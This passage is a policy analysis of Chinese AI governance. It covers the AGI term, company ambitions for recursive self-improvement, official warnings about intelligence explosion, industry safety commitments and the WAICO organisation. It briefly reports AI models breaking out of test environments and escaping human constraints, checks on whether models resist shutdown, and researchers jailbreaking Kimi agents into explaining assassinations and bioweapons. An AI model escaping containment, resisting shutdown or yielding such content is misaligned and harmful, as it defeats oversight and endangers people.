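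A company may test its models without publishing the results, as DeepSeek has reportedly done for self-replication and hacking ability. Such tests may help DeepSeek's engineers, but customers and outside researchers cannot tell how difficult the tests were or what the company did about bad results. Requiring companies to report these results to regulators, and to publish a summary without the dangerous details, would be easier to introduce than requiring them to stop development at a red line. It would also give regulators evidence for deciding where that line should be.

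## AGI and superintelligence: how companies and the state speak of them

A red line matters more if people expect a model to reach it soon. Chinese officials and executives have said a fair amount about where AI is heading, but the usual Chinese term for AGI also has a much more modest meaning, and translators often have to guess which one the speaker meant.

### One term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "for general use". Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, lists three translations that depend on context: AGI, "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A chatbot that drafts letters, translates menus and corrects code is already general-purpose AI, whereas AGI would have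 to match people across most intellectual tasks.

In late April 2023 the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* appeared for the first time in the official summary of a meeting of the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body. The Politburo called for attaching importance to developing it, building an environment for innovation and preventing risks. Jiang and Feng, in *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, translated the term as AGI for readers of the South China Morning Post. ChinaTalk, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, thought it was the first use of "AGI" in a statement attributed to Xi Jinping. Others distrust that translation. Two analysts at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, started with the Chinese term itself when asked about myths concerning Chinese AGI.

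The Politburo's single sentence about AI cannot settle much. In the meeting summary, it follows sentences on electric cars, charging stations and the power grid. The meeting also took place five months after the release of ChatGPT, when any government might have wanted more of that technology. Heide reports that the state-run Economic Daily, explaining the Politburo's sentence, defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That sounds like more than a chatbot, but the definition does not require human-level ability.

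The Beijing city government responded within weeks with plans to pool computing power for teams building large models, supply them with training data through a partnership of nine initial members, and support research on reasoning and agents. The plans also called for work on "intent alignment", meaning methods for making a model do what people want. City officials evidently took AGI to mean a field of research centred on large models, and they left open how far that research would go. The 2023 sentence is therefore good evidence that the leadership wanted China to have the technology behind ChatGPT, but it does little to show that the leadership had made human-level AI a state goal.

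In other texts, the context helps show whether "general" means general-purpose or refers to AGI. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry spoke of "general" large models and industry-specific ones, so "general" there meant general-purpose. But the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city helped found in 2020, works on agents with core human cognitive abilities, so its name refers to AGI. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan (2026) reports Elon Musk's view that people may no longer control AI once *tongyong rengong zhineng* has been achieved. General-purpose AI was already in daily use by then, so the term must mean AGI here.

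The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is hardest to interpret in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the relevant sentence. The sentence encourages innovation in areas such as agents and embodied AI, then calls for exploring paths for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. "Exploring paths" suggests something that does not exist yet, which favours reading the term as AGI. But a planner could also explore ways to develop a technology already in use.

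The clause is less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. In the comments on the post, one reader pointed out that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more, because its priorities usually affect provincial leaders' promotions. Both may be right. Provincial leaders now have a reason to support *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and can interpret the term in the way that suits their province.

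### What companies want and what they expect

Company statements are clearer, but they mix goals with forecasts. An executive may want superintelligence but not expect it soon, or may expect it but not think it dangerous.

In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the "ultimate goal", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. Few statements by Chinese executives are as ambitious. Wu had a commercial reason to make this one, since Alibaba sells the cloud computing that such systems would need.

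Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was far more cautious at the release of the GLM-4.6 model that autumn. Zhang said that reaching human levels by 2030 might mean surpassing people in one or several respects while "still falling far short in many areas". *Zhipu AI CEO*, in The Independent Singapore, reports that Zhang also considered superintelligence too vague an idea to put a timeline on.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, sounded more confident in June 2026. Its co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. His forecast was about catching up with an American rival, so it does not contradict Zhang's earlier statement about 2030.

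In September, Z.ai said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a US$5 billion fundraising round on its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. A budget is better evidence of intent than a speech, but the 60% also covers ordinary model development, and Z.ai did not say how much would go to self-training.

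A self-training system is a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. ByteDance researchers and colleagues from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a plan for recursive self-improvement on 17 September 2026. According to CNA, *The Last AI Built by Humans* describes five stages. At first, an AI only carries out improvement procedures that engineers have designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. In the final stage, it keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves.

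An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond the task and carries over to later versions of the system, so a chatbot that corrects one of its own answers does not qualify. The researchers expect faster progress in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery, but give no timetable.

Other companies are also working on AI that improves itself. MiniMax researchers wrote earlier in 2026 that their model could update its memory and build new skills while running training experiments, and that the results fed back into its learning. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

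The ByteDance paper also gives an economic reason for this work, arguing that automated research could shorten development and cut labour and computing costs. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than their American competitors, so they have good reason to want those savings even if they have no interest in superintelligence.

Statements about danger are rarer and more specific. The ByteDance researchers and their co-authors want developers to check every self-made update in a verified test environment before deploying it. DeepSeek recommends limiting agents' permissions and requiring human approval for important operations, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. A DeepSeek researcher's remarks on openness and Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro were also about particular harms, mainly hacking. These developers treat danger as an engineering problem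 in a product.

*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) contrasts the founders of Chinese AI companies with Sam Altman, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The Chinese founders do not give such warnings. Chan argues that they expect runaway self-improvement much later than their American counterparts do, because they have limited computing power and have made slower progress.

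The idea of superintelligence is not new in China. In 2015 the computer scientist Huang Tiejun wrote about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building one and listed recursive self-improvement among the reasons it might outdo people. So founders who say nothing about superintelligence have probably heard the argument. Some may find it premature, and others may see little advantage in telling the regulators who approve their launches that their products could cause human extinction.

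jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. Wu's speech is an obvious exception. The work on self-improvement also makes this a difficult position to hold for long, because a system that keeps improving its own methods has no particular reason to stop at the human level.

### "AI Plus" and the language of use

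The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mainly about using AI. It calls for "AI-native" companies that build their operations around the technology, agents that businesses can rent as a service, and agents in public administration. It also calls for large models for science and new ways of doing science with AI. The policy sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

The Jamestown Foundation overstates the evidence when it concludes that the policy "elevated AGI to the level of long-term national planning". None of the passages it quotes from the policy contains *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and it relies on phrases such as "AGI-adjacent capabilities" to connect them to AGI. It also links the industry ministry's June 2025 meeting to AGI, although the ministry was talking about general-purpose models for factories.

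At the April 2025 Politburo study session, Xi similarly asked for AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications" (Xinhua, 2025). He also asked for advances in basic theory and for Chinese control of essential software and hardware. A government that wanted AGI would need both, but so would one that only wanted to avoid depending on American suppliers.

### Official warnings in 2026

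Official and party outlets began to discuss superintelligence more openly in 2026. In February, People's Daily (2026), the party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng doubted that the usual training on human feedback would work for a superintelligence. Because such a system might be self-aware, Zeng thought it would be safer for it to develop its own empathy and moral intuition than to follow rules imposed from outside. Zeng would rather slow down slightly and build solid safety foundations than rush and lead humanity into irreversible danger.

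Zeng's preference for a slower pace is unusual in an official newspaper, but Zeng is a scientist and did not speak for the government. China Daily published excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

Li Meng, a former vice minister of science, took a calmer view at a forum in Beijing in March. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary (2026), Li wanted to move from "AGI anxiety" to people and machines evolving together. Li also said that AI must never acquire abilities beyond human control.

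In September, TC260 called for vigilance over self-improving AI in the preface to version 3.0 of the Framework. TC260 treats self-improvement as already under way and loss of control over it as an open question.

Much of the surrounding text follows Xi. The preface opens with a sentence from Xi's speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, and the principle on preventing loss of control repeats his formula that AI must always remain under human control. The passage on self-improvement is more detailed than that formula. However, TC260's statement of principles also makes AI innovation the "first priority", and TC260 does not pair the warning with any limit on research into self-improvement.

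### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest official language came on 16 November 2026 in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in *Qiushi* under the name Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan sets out four obstacles to global governance of AI, the second of which is that risks cross borders. Here Qing Yuan lists deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, and military escalation caused by a machine's mistake, then turns to something "more alarming".

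Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, probably referring to the models that broke out of test environments in the summer. Qing Yuan also writes that during an intelligence explosion (*zhineng baofa*, 智能爆发), AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that a major risk to human survival may even emerge.

*Zhineng baofa* is the term for an "intelligence explosion", in which self-improving AI becomes far more capable in a short time. This technical sense fits the essay better than a looser one, because the next words are about AI developing its own goals and the essay earlier mentions agents that keep evolving by themselves. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers do take the term more loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence.

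The ideas were not new to Chinese officials, since TC260 had listed AI that seeks power as a risk since 2024, but their appearance in *Qiushi* was new. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn how the leadership thinks, and its editors would probably not print a claim about human survival that the leadership objected to.

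That does not make the passage policy, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website had mostly reported other people's views on loss of control, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance and Yann LeCun's opinion that people were projecting human behaviour onto machines. In November, the journal itself made the claim. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website republished the section on obstacles as a separate article and kept the sentence on human survival, which editors could easily have cut if they regretted it.

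Qing Yuan's proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to share tools for finding risks, draw red lines, and leave industry room to experiment. Cooperation would start with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and public health. Qing Yuan does not propose slowing AI development and offers no specific remedy for an intelligence explosion.

Other official voices openly dismissed American alarm. In September the foreign ministry called proposals to slow AI development "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). In late November, the Global Times piece *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* ridiculed a New York Times article predicting that China would panic over AI, and cited "AI Plus" as evidence of calm, considered policy.

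These statements are less contradictory than they look, because a party writer can believe both that AI may threaten humanity and that an American call to slow down is meant to hold China back. A writer can also take the danger seriously without wanting to stop AI development. Zhong Yan wrote in July that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, but insisted that refusing to develop or use AI was not the answer.

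The word "superintelligence" has also entered diplomacy. In September 2026 Donald Trump began to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it respected the change and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The reply was a courtesy to an American president and is very weak evidence of how close Chinese officials think superintelligence is.

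### The argument that China is not racing to AGI

For years, several AI experts insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, tested this view by interviewing a dozen specialists over two weeks and reading the primary sources they sent. The Jamestown Foundation traced terms through policy documents and compared them with companies' actions. The interviews' weakness is that they depend on who agrees to talk and which documents they recommend, while tracing terms can mislead if *tongyong* is mistranslated.

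People who argue that China is not racing to build AGI usually rely on three premises, one of which is that the state cares most about applications. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese policymakers worry far more about spreading AI through the economy quickly than about AGI. The "AI Plus" initiative and the 2025 Politburo session support this view.

The Jamestown Foundation objects that the party sees applications and frontier research as parts of one strategy, in which wide use brings in money and political support for breakthroughs. This is a fair point, and the five-year plan does contain a clause on *tongyong rengong zhineng*. But a strategy can help to produce AGI without having AGI as its goal, and the state texts set numerical targets for adoption but none for AGI.

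Public spending also appears to match the policy documents. A contributor to the DigiChina *Forum*, Stanford's collection of expert comments, notes that after ChatGPT the government worked on market reform and nationwide access to computing power and data, instead of concentrating resources on a few chosen AGI companies.

Exceptions include the Beijing institute and an AGI software centre that the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in 2024. Some provinces offer large subsidies under the name of "general AI", although the contests they hold are partly about industrial applications. A 2023 contest in Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 companies and opened alongside a centre for combining general AI with industry. A larger difficulty for the premise is that developers could use shared computing power for very different purposes, such as training a customer service bot or automating AI research.

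The last premise is that companies depend on the state and will therefore follow its priorities. They need approval to launch public chatbots, and regulators could restrict a product at any time. They are also under financial pressure to build products they can sell. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

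But a company that depends on approval can still choose its own research goals. Wu set superintelligence as Alibaba's goal a month after the State Council published a policy on AI adoption, and Z.ai has raised billions of dollars for its models. Wu's words suggest that a large Chinese company can speak this way without getting into trouble. The Jamestown Foundation takes them as a sign that the party-state now considers AGI attainable and necessary, which is a less safe inference.

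All three premises concern what people in China want, but a lack of chips might explain much of the same behaviour. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian considers advanced chips and memory the binding limit, and says abundant electricity cannot make up for a shortage of them. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and warns against treating ambitions in Chinese policy documents as achievements.

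If a shortage of chips explains China's apparent restraint, that restraint could disappear once developers have more chips, or once self-improving AI lets them do more with the chips they have. Chan observes that Chinese companies are already trying to move faster to close the gap with American models. A company trying only to catch up does much the same research as one racing to AGI.

The argument is therefore sound for the central government up to 2025, whose documents and spending both emphasised use. It has become weaker for companies, several of which now openly work on self-improvement. The evidence from 2026 shows more government concern about very advanced AI, but no clear decision to pursue it or hold it back.

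### What companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The state-backed AI Industry Alliance organised the signing. In July 2025, companies signed a revised version at a World AI Conference session convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association. Zhang and colleagues report that five of these companies had not signed the original.

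The table compares the main promises with Chinese law and with what companies have done.

| Promise | What it adds to binding law | What companies have done |
|---|---|---|
| Assess safety before releasing models and services (2024) | The law requires this for public services that can influence opinion; the promise also covers a model released only as weights | DeepSeek says it assesses its models during development; few companies publish results |
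| Test throughout a model's life, including red-teaming and alignment checks (2024) | No AI-specific rule requires regular red-teaming | DeepSeek says it does red-teaming |
| Manage vulnerabilities and fix them promptly (2024) | Partly overlaps with duties on network security and on correcting models | Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain assassinations and biological weapons |
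| Assess abuse in "frontier fields" and prevent it in high-risk settings (2025) | No specific equivalent | DeepSeek has reportedly tested self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results; Moonshot published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Of the companies' promises, the 2025 addition comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. Zhang and colleagues see it as a "possible nod" to preventing catastrophic misuse. The wording concerns people who abuse AI, so a company could keep this promise without testing whether its model would resist a shutdown command. The 2024 promise of alignment checks could cover such tests, but the companies did not specify which checks they would run.

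The promises also set no threshold for what counts as a bad test result, and a company that commits to testing has not committed to delaying a release if the results are bad. Z.ai's plan for a self-training system makes this more pressing, since the system could change between tests.

Few people outside the companies and the government can check what they say about AGI. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent AI safety work in China has almost no funding, even though the country has 539 billionaires. Charities must register, accept government supervision and operate under party leadership, and philanthropists have not built a large fund for the field. Graduates who care about AI risk usually have to find another career. Some start-ups now sell safety services to AI developers, but they may hesitate to criticise their customers in public.

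That leaves most of the checking to state bodies. CAICT could use its voluntary tests to check whether signatories are keeping their promises, but the public would find out only if CAICT stopped anonymising most of its results.

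## Capacity building as China's main offer in AI diplomacy

When Chinese diplomats propose international cooperation on AI, they usually discuss access to the technology before its dangers. Their term for providing this access is capacity building (*nengli jianshe*, 能力建设), which means helping other countries develop, use and govern AI. On 9 November 2026, three days after China ratified the WAICO agreement, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, Xinhua reported. "Global South" is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

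### What the offer consists of

In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, Yao (2026) contrasts "technology transfer" with "capacity co-building". Yao thinks that selling equipment, opening access to a platform or running a short course can leave a country dependent on its supplier, whereas co-building should leave the country able to continue alone. China's offer has six parts, and it has promised more on some than on others.

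| Part | What a country gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Courses for officials, engineers and researchers | The 5,000 places Xi Jinping pledged in July 2026 |
| Computing and infrastructure | Data centres, chips and networks | Skyvast Cloud, a Malaysian company that uses Chinese AI chips |
| Open models | Weights it can run and adapt | Malaysia's national AI platform, which has adapted models from Z.ai |
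| Data | Local datasets and the skill to manage them | Yao's proposal for models in languages with little digital text |
| Standards | Common specifications that let systems work together | A planned function of WAICO |
| Help with regulation | Testing methods and people who can apply them | Yao's proposal for shared safety evaluation tools |

Capacity building overlaps with aid, export promotion and joint work on safety. Suppose a health ministry wants AI to find tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The project is aid if China pays for the system and Chinese staff run it, and export promotion if the ministry buys it from a Chinese company with a loan from a Chinese state bank. Either arrangement becomes capacity building when local staff learn to run the system, check its errors and replace it with a better one if they find one. In joint safety work, two governments might test together whether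 an AI agent obeys a stop command, and both may already have all the capacity they need.

One project can be several of these at once, so an agreement's label is not very informative. It is more useful to ask what the ministry could still do if the Chinese supplier left.

### From principles to a plan

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a study led from Tsinghua University (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), lists the initiative's main ideas as openness, equality, respect for sovereignty, mutual benefit and development. China wanted to widen access to AI and close what it calls the global intelligence gap. But the initiative was a declaration, with no organisation or budget to carry it out.

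In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on capacity building that China had sponsored. The resolution is a recommendation and does not oblige any country to provide chips or training, but it gave China wording that other governments had accepted. In September 2025 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China and Russia, cited the resolution for the principle that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* has the text in English. The principle does not entitle countries to receive AI from others, but it helps governments that want to criticise export controls.

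China's action plan of September 2024 was more practical. It covered infrastructure, industrial uses, education, data and safety, and in it China promised ten courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. That December, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends on AI capacity building at the UN. Such groups are informal caucuses that can coordinate positions and keep a subject on the agenda but cannot bind anyone.

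Premier Li Qiang presented the thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Guey and colleagues list its principles as benefiting the people, sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The list includes safety, but most of the other principles concern who gets to use AI and on what terms.

These promises became easier to check over the two years because some, such as the ten courses, could be counted, unlike "mutual benefit". But figures for what China has delivered are much harder to find than the promises, and a count of courses would not show whether the participants later built or regulated anything. Yao's best example of working capacity is Malaysia, where local organisations run and adapt Chinese technology. That owes at least as much to Chinese companies' decision to publish their models' weights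 as to any diplomatic plan.

### How WAICO came about

Li proposed WAICO in the same speech. Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. By June 2026 the emphasis had moved from writing guidelines to sharing the technology, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) was presenting WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital and intelligence divide.

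Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists 29 founding members and describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO, which is not part of the UN, is meant to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

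The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reported that the founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, together with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more governments that signed two weeks later: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November there were 38 signatories.

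RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises a more ambitious list from a Chinese research institute. It includes a fund for training and computing infrastructure, common ways of classifying the risks of large models, and joint work on deepfake detection and cross-border AI attacks. The institute does not speak for WAICO's members, and the foreign ministry's announcement of the signing does not mention a fund.

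That announcement also does not specify organs, voting rules or contributions, which matter more than the statement of purpose. If each member has one vote, 37 other governments could outvote China. If decisions need consensus, any member could block them, including China or a small state such as Dominica. If China provides most of the funding, it may have the most influence whatever the voting rule.

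WAICO is also still being set up. In November Guo spoke of preparatory work and of getting the organisation running. Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree that took effect on 26 November. Клерк.ру, a Russian business site, reports that the whole agreement took effect that day too, but it may have confused the agreement with the decree.

### Xi's speech

Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference the day after the signing. Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he described WAICO as a major step by China to answer the call of the Global South.

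Xi also pledged that China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years (Caixin Global, 2026). China would open centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groups of countries, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It would also install Mazu, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

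The training pledge is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or ten per country if a hundred countries share them equally. Ten well-chosen people could make a real difference to a small regulator with nobody able to test a model, but they would fill few of the jobs in a national AI industry. Mazu may bring quicker benefits, since storm warnings help even people who never use a chatbot. Whether it builds capacity depends on whether local forecasters can maintain and correct it.

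Xi also criticised foreign restrictions on chips and said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation instead of one country's solo effort. *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026), in the Italian newspaper La Verità, took this to mean that cooperation must not get stuck on safety. That reading is rather uncharitable, since Xi spoke in the same address of keeping AI safe and controllable, but the numerical pledges were all about using AI.

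### Where the Tsinghua study places WAICO

Guey and colleagues tried to measure what was new about WAICO. Their draft dates from June 2026, a month before WAICO was founded, so they worked from China's proposal rather than the signed agreement.

They compared fifteen international bodies and documents, including WAICO, the EU AI Act and the African Union's AI strategy. For each one they used public texts to record who may join, how developed the organisation is and which principles it emphasises. They scored each principle 0, 0.5 or 1 and combined five of them in an index:

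orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2 to +3. A body that fully emphasised the first three principles and half-emphasised the other two would score 3 − 1 = 2. Membership has a separate scale, from 0 (closed) to 1 (open to all). The last column below shows how fully formed each organisation is, with one point for each of five features: a published charter, permanent staff, funding, rules for making decisions and a settled list of members.

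| Body or document | Orientation | Openness of membership | Organisation (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

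Among the cases Guey and colleagues compared, only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative were open to all and strongly emphasised sovereignty and development. None of the eight Western and like-minded cases made development a central goal, while six of the other seven did. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, since Western-led bodies concentrate on rights and safety and most bodies focused on development are regional.

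The gap is narrower than it seems. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to all, scores +1.0, and it would have tied with the 2023 initiative if the researchers had scored a single principle half a point differently. They have not yet checked whether independent coders would reach the same scores.

The index also treats safety and development as opposites, so emphasis on one cancels emphasis on the other. The UN's score of zero could mean that it emphasizes both strongly or neither at all. This is a serious limitation for judging China's offer, because Chinese officials say that the two goals belong together.

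The researchers expected members to come mainly from developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, and the founding list largely matches this. They expected no political test for entry, which is consistent with a membership that includes both Brazil and Belarus. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders committed themselves to shared democratic values. Brazil and Serbia belong to both organizations, so at least some governments see no need to choose between them.

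### The case for starting with development

China's argument starts from the claim that unequal access to AI is itself a failure of governance. The inequality is large. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites figures showing that 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. Training a leading model costs far more than most research institutions can afford.

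China can fairly say that it shares more of its best models than American companies do, but it cannot speak as a country excluded from AI development. Okolo and Raji name Baidu alongside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that set the terms for everyone else, and they report that China holds about 70% of AI patents, compared with 14% for the United States.

Calling the gap a governance failure also needs care. A village without electricity has a development problem that no AI treaty caused. The claim fits better where someone's decision creates the gap, as with a ban on chip sales, or where a government has to rely on a system it cannot inspect. In the second case, the lack of capacity is also a safety problem.

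The next premise is that rules made without developing countries lack legitimacy. According to the Chinese institute, China told the UN that a small number of developed countries must not dictate global AI rules. Okolo and Raji, who have no stake in WAICO, similarly complain that the EU AI Act, the Global Partnership on AI and the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, are gaining influence although most developing countries had no part in shaping them. For example, a Kenyan company that sells software in Europe must follow European rules that no Kenyan official voted on.

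This premise supports giving developing countries a say, but it does not show that they need WAICO to get one, since the UN dialogue on AI is open to every state. By the same standard, WAICO is not yet more legitimate than the clubs it criticises, because it has only 38 members, is based in Shanghai and has no published voting rules.

China concludes from these two premises that cooperation should begin with development. This does not quite follow, because the premises show that developing countries should have access and a voice, but not that governments should take up development first. The argument needs a further premise, for instance that countries will not or cannot apply safety rules until they have some AI capacity of their own.

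This argument is persuasive for everyday harms. A ministry with nobody who can test a model will not enforce a testing rule, and a government that sees no benefit from AI has little reason to spend money on policing it. The argument is much weaker for the most dangerous models, because only a few countries can build them, and those countries could agree on limits now without waiting for others to catch up. Yao puts the Chinese position more cautiously, as "equal emphasis on development and security", with security as a bottom line that states must hold. Few safety advocates would object to that principle, but they might object that it lacks the numbers and deadlines attached to the courses and weather systems.

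### Standards, markets and rights

Critics say that China gains influence over technical standards in return, among other benefits. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open models spread Chinese standards to the Global South. Once a country's engineers have built around Chinese models and formats, a foreign rival has to adapt to them or stay out of that market. Standards can also have political content. For example, a country that borrowed China's test for public chatbots would need to rewrite the questions on "socialist core values" for itself.

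Europe does much the same. Okolo and Raji describe how EU rules on data and AI spread to countries with different needs and weaker enforcement. This is good evidence that China's behaviour is not unusual, but it does not help a country that wants to write its own standards when both China and the EU are offering to write them.

China's offer also has commercial motives. Webster suggests that people who build on Alibaba's free Qwen models may send more business to Chinese cloud providers, and the Jamestown Foundation adds that open models help widen the market for Chinese chips. China usually replies that both sides gain, and often they do. For example, a good free model is just as useful to a hospital even if Alibaba released it hoping to sell the hospital storage.

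The hospital can replace downloaded weights in an afternoon if its software is well designed, but a data centre full of Chinese chips would commit it for years. Lawfare expects no country to win this contest outright, because adopters deliberately diversify their suppliers, but it warns that a country's position grows stronger over time when others build on its technology. Yao calls Malaysia's arrangement "sovereign" because Malaysians control the data and the platform, although important parts of the underlying technology are Chinese.

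The human rights objection is that governments could use the capacity they gain to violate rights. Training in video analysis could help a city manage traffic, but it could also help police track critics of the government. WAICO has no human rights requirement for membership, and its members include Belarus, Iran and Russia.

Defenders of WAICO can answer that these states will use AI whether or not anyone invites them to join, and that a body which admits only governments that behave well cannot influence the others. The UN admits these states too, but it ties its work on AI to human rights, while WAICO's published aims so far offer only the words "safe", "fair" and "people-centered". WAICO's members could still agree on limits to surveillance, but that looks unlikely given who they are.

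### What the members want

Leaders who spoke in Shanghai asked for different things. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan wanted governance to cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics, and offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, such as wider access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, talked mostly about crime. He wanted to use AI against online fraud and human trafficking, and welcomed China's part in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders.

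Conference guests tend to be polite to their host, so these speeches are weak evidence of what the governments think in private. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports a slightly more detached view from an Asian diplomat, who told Reuters that China was making inroads in Southeast Asia through capacity building and "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

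Many of these countries have their own AI plans. Brazil intends to invest 23 billion reais (about US$4 billion) in AI over four years, and India is building datasets in more than 22 Indian languages. The UN also offers help. Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, praised China's open models and said that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity building. The UN was about to propose a global fund for AI development.

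American policy may push some governments closer to Beijing, because waiting for American chip licences gives them another reason to consider Chinese hardware. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a US rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, both founders of WAICO.

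### Export controls against the offer

Three months after Xi's speech, China proposed export controls of its own. The commerce ministry's draft of 16 October 2026 covers many of the technologies that a country would need to build up its own AI. It would ban companies from exporting six of the 23 AI technologies on the list and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

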